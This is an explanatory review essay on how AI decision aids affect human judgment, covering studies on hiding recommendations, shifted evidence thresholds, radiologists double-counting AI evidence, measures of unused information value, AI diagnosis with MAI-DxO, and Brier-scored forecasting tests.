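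A decision aid that starts with a recommendation changes the user's task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller describe a forensic analyst who must decide whether a file matches a suspect. If the software first suggests a match, the analyst must also decide whether to trust it, and may confuse the two decisions.

Miller meant the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the extra effort is worthwhile. The aid still makes assessments when it picks A and C from a long list of diseases and rates how strongly a symptom counts for or against each. It leaves out only the last step, combining these assessments into one answer.

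### Adding up the weight of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the new XAI*, built an aid of this kind. For each fact, it compares how probable the fact is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if true / probability of the fact if false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the fact makes no difference. Adding the weights to the logarithm of the starting odds gives the logarithm of the new odds.

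Suppose that bacteria cause one sore throat in nine, so the starting odds of a bacterial infection are 1 to 8, and that a patient has the three symptoms below. The frequencies are invented. The weights are base-2 logarithms, so a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them.

| Symptom | Frequency in bacterial infections | Frequency in other sore throats | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
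| Pus on the tonsils | 40% | 10% | +2 |
| Fever | 80% | 40% | +1 |
| Cough | 15% | 60% | −2 |

The weights add up to +1, so the odds double to 1 to 4, which is the 20% chance in the antibiotics example. An evaluative aid would show the three weights but not the 20%.

In the example, an infection is still unlikely despite the positive total, because it was unlikely to begin with and the weights leave that out. A reader who relies on the total could miss this. Le and colleagues avoided the problem by using data in which every hypothesis was equally common, which is not true of diseases. Adding the weights also assumes that the symptoms are independent, both among patients with the infection and among those without it. If pus and fever tend to occur together for some other reason, adding both weights counts part of the evidence twice.

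Le and colleagues suggest that people can correct some errors by deciding how much each fact should matter. For example, a skin specialist who sees that the aid has given a high weight to dense hair in a photograph can ignore the hair. This requires enough expertise to know that hair is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

### Three designs tested on house prices

In an earlier experiment in 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina gave people an AI's explanation without its recommendation. Kornowicz reports that these people made better decisions and also learned from the task, which matters if they later face similar cases without the AI. According to Le and colleagues, however, the AI in that experiment was always right, so the study could not show whether hiding the recommendation helps people avoid the AI's errors.

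Le and colleagues tested this with 302 people recruited online. Each person judged whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age, location and quality of construction. One group saw the AI's prediction and the weights for it. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction, so they did not know which price the weights referred to. To test Miller's approach, a third group saw the weights for all three prices and no prediction.

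People also said how likely each price was. The researchers graded these estimates with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better.

| Shown to participants | Brier score | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its weights | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
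| Weights for the hidden prediction | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Weights for all three prices | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The third group did best overall and took no longer than the others. Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with the AI's errors in both groups, but the second group also benefited much less when the AI was right. In a follow-up, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw the weights for only one unnamed price often gave up on the weights and relied on what they knew about houses. Le and colleagues think the explanations in Gajos and Mamykina's experiment worked better because people could more easily see how they related to the answer.

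The test favoured hiding the prediction, because the researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Compared with the third group, people who saw the prediction rejected about 7 percentage points fewer of the right answers but accepted about 21 points more of the wrong ones. Showing the prediction would produce more correct answers if the AI's error rate were below about 24%, assuming everyone who avoided a wrong prediction chose the true price. If only half of them did, the threshold would be about 39%. Every group had AI help, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the designs worked better than no help.

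The third design did not protect people from misleading weights either, because hiding the AI's conclusion does not correct errors in how it weighs the evidence. For one expensive house, the weights favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone in the follow-up who saw the weights for all three prices chose medium.

### An experiment that found no gain

Kornowicz ran a test with 375 people in Germany in October 2024. Each participant saw 20 characteristics of four individuals, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for better estimates. The AI's evidence was how much each characteristic contributed to its estimate, shown in bar charts and in words.

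| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The AI alone scored 0.178, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The group that tested Miller's approach had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Each person made only four estimates, so scores varied a lot and the experiment could easily have missed a gain as small as the 0.023 that Le and colleagues found. The AI was only slightly better than unaided people, 44% of whom beat it, so any kind of help had little room to improve scores.

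In the evaluative group, people had to click two buttons to see the arguments for and against, and 57 of the 91 did so every time. Kornowicz regards this as superficial engagement, which may be too harsh on those who opened everything, but the other 34 skipped some of the evidence despite the bonus. When people described how they had decided, each of the four groups with AI help averaged between 1.6 and 2.0 mentions of the individuals' characteristics, compared with 3.1 for people without help. This suggests that the AI's evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking even when they had no answer to copy.

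### Equal accuracy with different errors

Accuracy and Brier scores can hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose two analysts each review 100 guilty suspects and 100 innocent ones. The first flags 69 of the guilty and 7 of the innocent. The second flags 93 of the guilty and 31 of the innocent. Both are right 81% of the time, but the second accuses more than four times as many innocent people.

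Signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller used, separates how well people can tell the two groups apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. It starts from the hit rate *H* (the share of real cases that someone identifies) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of other cases that the person wrongly identifies). The function *Z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

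sensitivity *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Both analysts have a sensitivity of about 2, so they are equally good at telling guilt from innocence. The first has a criterion of about 0.5 and the second about −0.5, which means the second needs less evidence to say yes.

Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some of the words were meant to mislead. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers made sure that 70% of them were right. People did ten rounds with feedback and ten without.

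| Help | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| AI's answer | −0.19 |
| AI's answer with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| AI's answer and a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| The evidence and uncertainty to explore, with no answer | −0.09 (not significant) |

Brier scores and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw the AI's answer required less evidence (a lower criterion) than people with no AI. For the first analyst, lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise hits from 69 to about 80 and false alarms from 7 to about 12. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. The group that explored the evidence without an answer took longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the group that saw only the answer.

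Benk and Miller conclude that evaluative designs keep people's standards of evidence stable, but their results support this only weakly. Standards fell by 0.09 when the aid gave no answer and by 0.19 when it gave only the answer. Each estimate had a standard error of 0.06, so the two designs may not differ. Miller co-wrote both studies that favour the approach, while Kornowicz, who worked independently, found no benefit.

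The researchers call the lower criterion a "hidden bias", but as with any decision threshold, whether it does harm depends on how serious each of the two errors is. The unaided group was already cautious, and a doctor who misses too many cancers might benefit from a lower criterion. The problem is that the display changes the trade-off between errors without anyone choosing to change it, and comparing accuracy would not reveal this.

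People also decide whether they know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer difficult questions. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with AI available almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, yet were almost twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

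The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the AI is often right and answering more questions may be sensible. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because uncertainty can prompt people to look for better information. For example, a doctor who no longer feels unsure has less reason to order a test.

### Reasons attached to an answer

In Benk and Miller's experiment, the criterion fell most when the answer came with an explanation. Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied this combination in *AI Transparency Paradox*, with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 real cases. For each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw ChatGPT-4o's advice, and then divided the points again. The AI's diagnoses were right about 73% of the time. Half of the advice came with clinical reasoning, such as the symptoms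 that pointed to appendicitis.

According to the paper's abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and reduced it by 4.6 when it was wrong. In the main results, the average rise is 6.3 points and the average fall is 4.9. These larger figures fit better with the reported overall gain of 3.2 points. With the AI right 73% of the time, they imply a gain of about 3.3 points, while the abstract's figures imply only 1.9. With either set, the AI would have to be wrong about half the time before explanations did more harm than good.

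The results look worse for the AI's diagnosis itself. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis.

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Before advice | After the AI's diagnosis | After the diagnosis with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
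| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who had been right lost about 44 points of accuracy when the AI disagreed with them without giving a reason, and a further 14 points when it also gave an explanation. Removing explanations would therefore leave about three-quarters of the loss, and it would lower accuracy by 14 points in the cases where the AI could have corrected a student's mistake.

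Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' changes of mind. Without explanations, students treated it as 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations raised these figures to 88% and 79%, so they made the advice more persuasive but barely helped students tell good advice from bad.

For some students, the AI gave probabilities for several diagnoses instead of naming one. Without explanations, this lowered students' accuracy from 89.0% to 85.7% when the AI was right but raised it from 10.4% to 18.2% when the AI was wrong. At the AI's actual error rate, the two effects almost cancel out, so giving probabilities mainly changed which cases students got wrong. When the AI was wrong, explanations did more harm if it gave probabilities than if it named one diagnosis, perhaps because a convincing explanation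 made students forget the uncertainty.

Many chatbots now show some of the reasoning behind their answers. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had a candidate's scores for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a score for how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, which was the most important of the three factors. They knew that the AI lacked this score, and they made their own decision before seeing its advice.

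In those later rounds, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its recommendation and 81.7% when they also saw its full reasoning. A shorter version of the reasoning had almost the same effect. The extra score improved people's accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning and by 15.0 with it. Part of that gap may exist because the reasoning had already helped a little in the first 20 rounds, which left less to gain. Even so, people who knew something important that the AI did not know gave that information less weight after reading an argument that left it out.

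Reasons can also make people too ready to reject. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied the first round of an MIT Solve competition for ideas to improve health equity. The 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries. In some cases they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and in some cases they also saw its reasons. Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the AI gave reasons, they followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but no more often on factual ones. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

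In a later account of the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that evaluators made better decisions with AI than without it, but that the reasons did not improve those decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes what appears to be a newer version, in which only the bare recommendations improved decision quality, and the reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have kept. That kind of error is serious in a first round, because a good entry that is rejected is out of the competition, while a weak one that gets through will be reviewed again.

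### Advice that comes late or on request

A designer can also keep the AI's answer but show it only after people have thought for themselves. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments. People decided whether two photographs showed the same man, as a border guard does with a passport. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

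In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and could ask for it on the other half. They asked about a quarter of the time, usually when they were unsure of a choice, and then followed the AI more than when its answer appeared automatically. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but missed chances to correct their own. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Marcoccia and colleagues likewise found that people said "I don't know" less often with AI advice, whether they requested it or simply saw it.

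In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score of how similar the two faces were. They asked for it on 13% of the pairs, apparently when they already doubted the AI, and were then less likely to follow the AI's answer. This reduced reliance on the AI, but when the AI was right, people who asked for the score did worse than those who saw it automatically. People who ask for more evidence may therefore be looking for reasons to disagree.

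In the third experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first on some pairs and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. When they saw it, they changed their minds 44% of the time. The table gives errors as a share of all decisions.

| Type of error | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer from the AI | 5.58% | 4.01% |
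| Accepted a wrong answer from the AI | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer | None | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice reduces over-reliance but makes people disregard correct advice. In the third experiment, people did follow correct advice less often when it appeared after a disagreement. But they saw it only on pairs where they had already reached the opposite conclusion, which is where they are hardest to persuade. Over all the pairs, they rejected fewer right answers than people who saw the advice immediately. The drawback is clearer in the first experiment, where people who had to ask for the AI's answer did worse on the pairs it got right.

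With delayed advice, people were right on 93.2% of the pairs. This was slightly better than the AI alone, but not significantly better than people who saw the AI's answer at once. In more than two-thirds of the cases where they sided with a wrong AI, they had made the same mistake on their own. The delay could not help in those cases because the person and the AI agreed, so no advice appeared.

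## Radiologists and the measurement of information that goes unused

In the face-matching experiments, people and the AI looked at the same photographs, but a radiologist often knows something the AI does not, such as whether the patient has a cough. The AI, in turn, may read the X-ray better. Together they have more information than either has alone, so their joint diagnoses should be better. The actual improvement depends on how much information the AI adds and how well the radiologist uses it, and researchers can measure the two separately.

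### Adding an AI's prediction or the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment they first published in 2023. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Along with the X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition.

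The history contained evidence, such as the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI's prediction was an assessment by a model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which used the image alone to estimate the probability of each of several conditions. The radiologists then gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

Most of the radiologists read X-rays from different patients in each condition. A group of 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so they would forget the AI's answer. Another 35 read each X-ray without the AI and then again with it.

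Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. The five had seen the histories, which may have favoured participants who also saw them. But the results were similar under several other standards, including one based on the other participants' answers.

The history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the experts' verdicts, a small but statistically significant gain. The AI's predictions produced no significant gain on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did use the predictions, since their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's.

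Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent helped radiologists, while uncertain predictions did harm. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that the patient did not have the condition. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

Better use of the AI could have improved the diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher predicted probability of it than a patient without it. Guessing would score 50%. The AI scored 85%, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own opinions would have scored 88%.

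These results do not show that evidence is generally more useful than an assessment, because the history was new to the radiologists, while the AI's prediction came from an image they already had. The experiment also did not test evidence from the image itself, such as an outline around the area that raised the AI's estimate.

### The value available and the value lost

If average accuracy does not change, either the AI added nothing or people wasted what it added. Amin and colleagues separate the two. They write *v* for the informational value of a signal, measured against having no information. If H is what the human knows and A is the AI's signal, the AI's marginal value is what it adds to the human's knowledge:

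v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

The benefit people actually get is smaller:

realised benefit = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

The penalty is the loss from using the signals imperfectly. For squared error and similar scores, Amin and colleagues prove that it equals the average distance between the human's answer and the ideal one. When the score is the share of correct answers, the penalty is the shortfall from the best possible score.

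Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a condition or not. A doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor sides with the AI 60% of the time, whichever of them is right.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Share of cases | Correct with best use | Correct with this doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56% | 56% | 56% |
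| Wrong | Right | 24% | 24% | 14.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 14% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| All cases | | 100% | 80% | 76% |

The doctor would do best by siding with the AI whenever they disagree, because the AI is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so v(H), the doctor's improvement over guessing without the AI, is 20 points. With the best use of the AI, the improvement v(A,H) is 30 points, so the AI's information can add 10 points, which is v(A|H). The doctor gains 6 of those 10 points and misses the other 4.

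A benchmark of the AI alone would show its 80% accuracy, and a trial with doctors would show a gain of 6 points. Neither would show that 4 more points were available, and a hospital needs to know that before choosing between a better model and better training.

The realised benefit can also be negative. If the AI were right only 65% of the time, its answers would add nothing to the doctor's, so v(A|H) would be zero. A doctor who still sided with the AI in 60% of disagreements would be right 67% of the time, down from 70% without it.

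"Best use" depends on what information the doctor and the AI share. If they share only yes-or-no answers, the doctor in the example can do no better than copy the AI. If both answers came with confidence levels, the doctor could overrule the AI when its confidence was low, and the best possible accuracy would rise above 80%.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind the radiologists' losses, one of which was giving the AI too little weight. They modelled each final opinion, in log odds, as a weighted sum of the radiologist's own opinion and the evidence in the AI's prediction. An ideal user would give each a weight of 1, after allowing for any overlap between them. The radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction only 0.26.

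The radiologists' other mistake was ignoring that they and the AI had examined the same X-ray. In the model that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence.

Double-counting can push an opinion in the wrong direction. Suppose the odds of a tumour are even before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist notices a shadow that quadruples the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The AI detects the same shadow and also a smooth edge, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, so it reports 67%.

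The smooth edge is the only new information in that report, so the radiologist should lower their estimate from 80% to 67%. A radiologist who treats the AI's odds as independent evidence multiplies their own odds of 4 to 1 by the AI's 2 to 1, gets 8 to 1, and raises the estimate to 89%, even though the new finding is reassuring.

Similarly, when the AI's prediction in the experiment was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists gave higher probabilities with it than without it, while an ideal user would have given lower ones.

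Underweighting the AI reduced the error from double-counting. In the tumour example, a radiologist who gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own opinion full weight would arrive at about 83%. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, would move them towards 89%.

If the AI in the example listed the shadow and the smooth edge, the radiologist could skip the one they had already counted, which they can't do with only a report of "67%". Amin and colleagues likewise suggest separating new from redundant information in what people see, and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

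The harm from double-counting depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the user's. In the model by Amin and colleagues, the human and the AI each average a set of equally informative clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. When the overlap is below one half, even a user who ignores it always gains from the AI, but when it is above one half, a weak AI harms such a user.

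In one example, the overlap is 67%, and the human's clues carry as much information as everyone had at the start. The human then does worse with the AI than alone until the AI has about 68% as much information as the human. Above about 110%, the AI alone does better than the pair. If the overlap exceeds 75%, the pair is never the best choice, however good the AI is.

Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

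### Estimating what people left unused

Nobody can observe everything a radiologist knows, so v(A|H) is hard to measure directly. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Jessica Hullman's group at Northwestern University starts from people's decisions instead. Information that influenced someone should show up in their decisions, so if it would still improve on those decisions, they did not make full use of it.

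The group calls the possible improvement the *agent-complementary information value*. For a signal V and a person's decisions D, it is:

ACIV = R(D,V) − R(D)

R is the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. Researchers can estimate it in four steps:

1. For many past cases, record the signal, the person's decision and the true outcome.
2. Train one model to predict the outcome from the decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the signal together.
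3. In each case, pick the action with the highest expected payoff according to each model.
4. Score both actions against the true outcome and average the difference.

In the example of the doctor and the AI, applying the method to the doctor's first answers gives 10 points, the amount the AI could add. Applying it to the doctor's final answers gives 4, the amount still unused after the doctor has seen the AI's answer.

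Hullman's group applied it to an existing experiment in which more than 5,000 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the task. People's decisions contained about 15% before they saw those predictions and only about 30% afterward.

The method also shows which clues people missed. A flickering face was the clue that could have most improved their unaided decisions, and the AI already used it well. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that people could still have used the flicker much better even after seeing the AI's prediction. Pointing out the flicker might help more than reporting a probability, but the experiment did not test that.

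A separate experiment by Hullman's group tested a similar idea. The 421 participants estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Two AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features whose meaning the researchers had disguised from the participants, so it had more information to add. With that AI, people's average error fell by 5.9 percentage points when they saw an ordinary explanation of its estimate, about the same as when they saw no explanation. Highlighting the features that gave the AI information people lacked reduced the error by 6.9 points.

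With the AI that had less to add, the highlighted explanation reduced the error by only 5.3 points. But averaged over all the displays, the two AIs differed by just 0.3 points. The researchers also built the extra information into the task, so the experiment shows that the method can work but doesn't show how often real AI systems have information their users lack.

The method requires people's decisions, the signal and the true outcome for the same cases, and enough cases to show how they vary together. To find out what an AI could add to unaided work, researchers have to record the decisions before people see its advice. Outcomes are often the hardest part, because doctors usually order a follow-up test only if they already suspect something, so the patients with known outcomes are not typical. In one application to chest X-rays, the group used blood tests as the outcome and found that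 five AI models and the radiologists' reports each contained information the other lacked.

The method also needs a payoff. If people can't agree on one, the group can check whether one signal is more valuable than another under every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

The method assumes an ideal user because it measures the best performance the information makes possible. That limit stays the same when a new display or a training course changes how people behave, so researchers can see whether the gap between the limit and people's performance is closing. But reaching the limit requires knowing exactly how the AI's errors relate to one's own. A large gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless, and part of it may be impossible to close.

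### Advice that ends the search

These measures hold the person's own information fixed, but people often look things up after receiving advice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having an infection, and would order a perfect laboratory test only if the chance of a wrong decision without it were above 30%. Without AI or the test, the doctor would be wrong half the time, so they order the test and always decide correctly. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, they would be wrong only 20% of the time without the test. They therefore skip it, and their accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

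This doctor has not made a mistake by skipping the test, because the effort saved outweighs the extra errors. The patient gains nothing from the saved effort and is worse off.

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study when this can happen if people can buy any amount of information, rather than only a perfect test or none. The cost depends on how much uncertainty the information removes. Harm then requires at least three possible states, as in the model of limited attention by Lipnowski and colleagues.

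In the paper's three-state example, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to stop testing when more tests would still improve the decision. With four states, advice can also draw the doctor's attention away from the distinctions that matter most. Whenever advice can do harm, there is also a case in which making it gradually more informative first worsens decisions and then improves them.

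The result applies to any signal, so a list of findings can end a search too early just as a diagnosis can. Evaluators should therefore record what people look up after receiving advice. A trial that gives everyone a fixed file of evidence would miss the effect.

### Using the AI's opinion without showing it

If people combine two opinions badly, someone else can combine them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

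The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgments from 10 datasets on skin cancer, colonoscopy, misinformation, online reviews and rearrest. In all 10, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a combined estimate of about 4.5 points.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Correct after seeing the AI's advice | Correct with a second person |
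|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw advice mostly kept their own answers, which protected them from the AI's errors but also meant they rejected many of its correct answers. The second person had no earlier answer to defend. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, the second person gained more from its correct answers than they lost from its errors.

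By these averages, always siding with the AI in a disagreement would have worked about as well as asking a second person. The procedure therefore did better than advice-taking, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and that person contributes information the advice-taking group did not have. In the example of the 70% doctor and the 80% AI, adding a second doctor with independent errors would raise accuracy to 82.6%, above the 80% that one doctor could reach with the AI's answer.

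The tiebreaker has to be reasonably good. Berger and colleagues also compared the procedure with advice that came with explanations, in 16 conditions. The procedure did better in 11, about the same in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

This design uses the AI's judgment without letting it influence anyone, so people can't copy the AI or double-count its evidence. But as with delayed advice in the face-matching experiment, nobody checks when the person and the AI make the same mistake. A hospital could measure how often this happens by having a second doctor review a random sample of the cases where the first doctor and the AI agree.

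### The case for taking the AI's diagnosis

All these ways of involving people assume that people have something to contribute. A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 challenges that assumption for some diagnoses. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

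With a gap that large, overruling the AI greatly reduces accuracy. If the errors on the hard cases were independent, a physician who sided with the AI in 60% of disagreements, regardless of which was right, would make the correct diagnosis only 64% of the time. Accepting every AI diagnosis would give 83%. To do better, evidence-only assistance would have to raise the physicians from 36% to more than 83%, and none of the experiments with fact-checkers or decision aids produced a gain close to that.

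The comparison left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases, as 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned. The result gives a generalist without access to a specialist a strong reason to take the system's diagnosis seriously, but it gives a specialist less reason to defer to it.

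The study is also unusual because the AI had to find the evidence itself. The test, introduced in the 2025 paper *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turns 304 published cases into step-by-step encounters. The physician or AI starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. The test scores both the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests.

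According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases. The second chooses up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between the listed diseases. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for consistency.

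DoNews describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Used alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 focused on nerve problems, ordered several tests and gave a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit. It proposed scurvy as a possible diagnosis and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed it.

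The decisive evidence came from a vitamin C test, and choosing that test required suspecting scurvy first. An evidence-only version of the system could hide its list of diseases and still reveal the answer, because most doctors would think of scurvy when they saw the test requested.

The two skills can still be measured separately, even though they depend on each other. A wrong diagnosis in this test can come from failing to request a finding or from misreading one, and the overall scores do not show which. An experimenter could find out by having the physicians and the AI each diagnose from the evidence the other had gathered.

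| | Physician makes the diagnosis | AI makes the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Physician gathers the evidence | 36% | ? |
| AI gathers the evidence | ? | 83% |

If physicians scored 75% with the AI's file, most of its advantage would come from choosing what to ask, and a hospital could use the AI to suggest tests while leaving the diagnosis to the physician. If they scored 40%, the advantage would come mainly from interpreting the evidence, and a hospital that withheld the AI's diagnosis would lose most of the benefit.

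Some indirect evidence suggests that interpretation matters. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 model did better than physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, including real emergency cases. The reported advantage was in reasoning, so better test selection probably does not explain all of MAI-DxO's lead.

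An AI that gathers evidence by requesting tests is also making recommendations, because each test costs money and may cause discomfort or delay. MAI-DxO reportedly spent between a third and a half as much as the physicians. But *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that the tests and referrals language models recommended in 200 other cases cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. A hospital that used an AI only to gather evidence would therefore still have to check whether the requested tests were worth ordering.

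## Forecasting tests that hold the evidence fixed

If physicians and an AI swapped case files, the results would show whether the AI's advantage came from finding evidence or from interpreting it. Researchers already run similar tests on AI systems alone, using questions about future events. Forecasting works well for this because the outcomes eventually show which probabilities were better, and because experimenters can control which documents a model sees. A forecast is an assessment, so these tests involve no recommendations.

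### Scoring a probability

Most of these tests use the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability, so lower scores are better. Suppose two people forecast rain:

| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Always saying 50% would score 0.25. Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. If the chance of rain is really 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point error, and this holds for errors of any size. Being off by 10 points on every question therefore adds 0.01 to the average score, which is about the size of the gaps between leading models.

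Some benchmarks convert the average score to a Brier Index, where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always saying 50% earns an index of 50, and perfect forecasts earn 100.

### The same model with different documents

An experimenter can learn what the evidence adds by keeping the model the same and changing the documents. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with a system built on GPT-4 in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

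| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without news articles | 0.206 |
| GPT-4 with news articles | 0.186 |
| Full system, with extra training in forecasting | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

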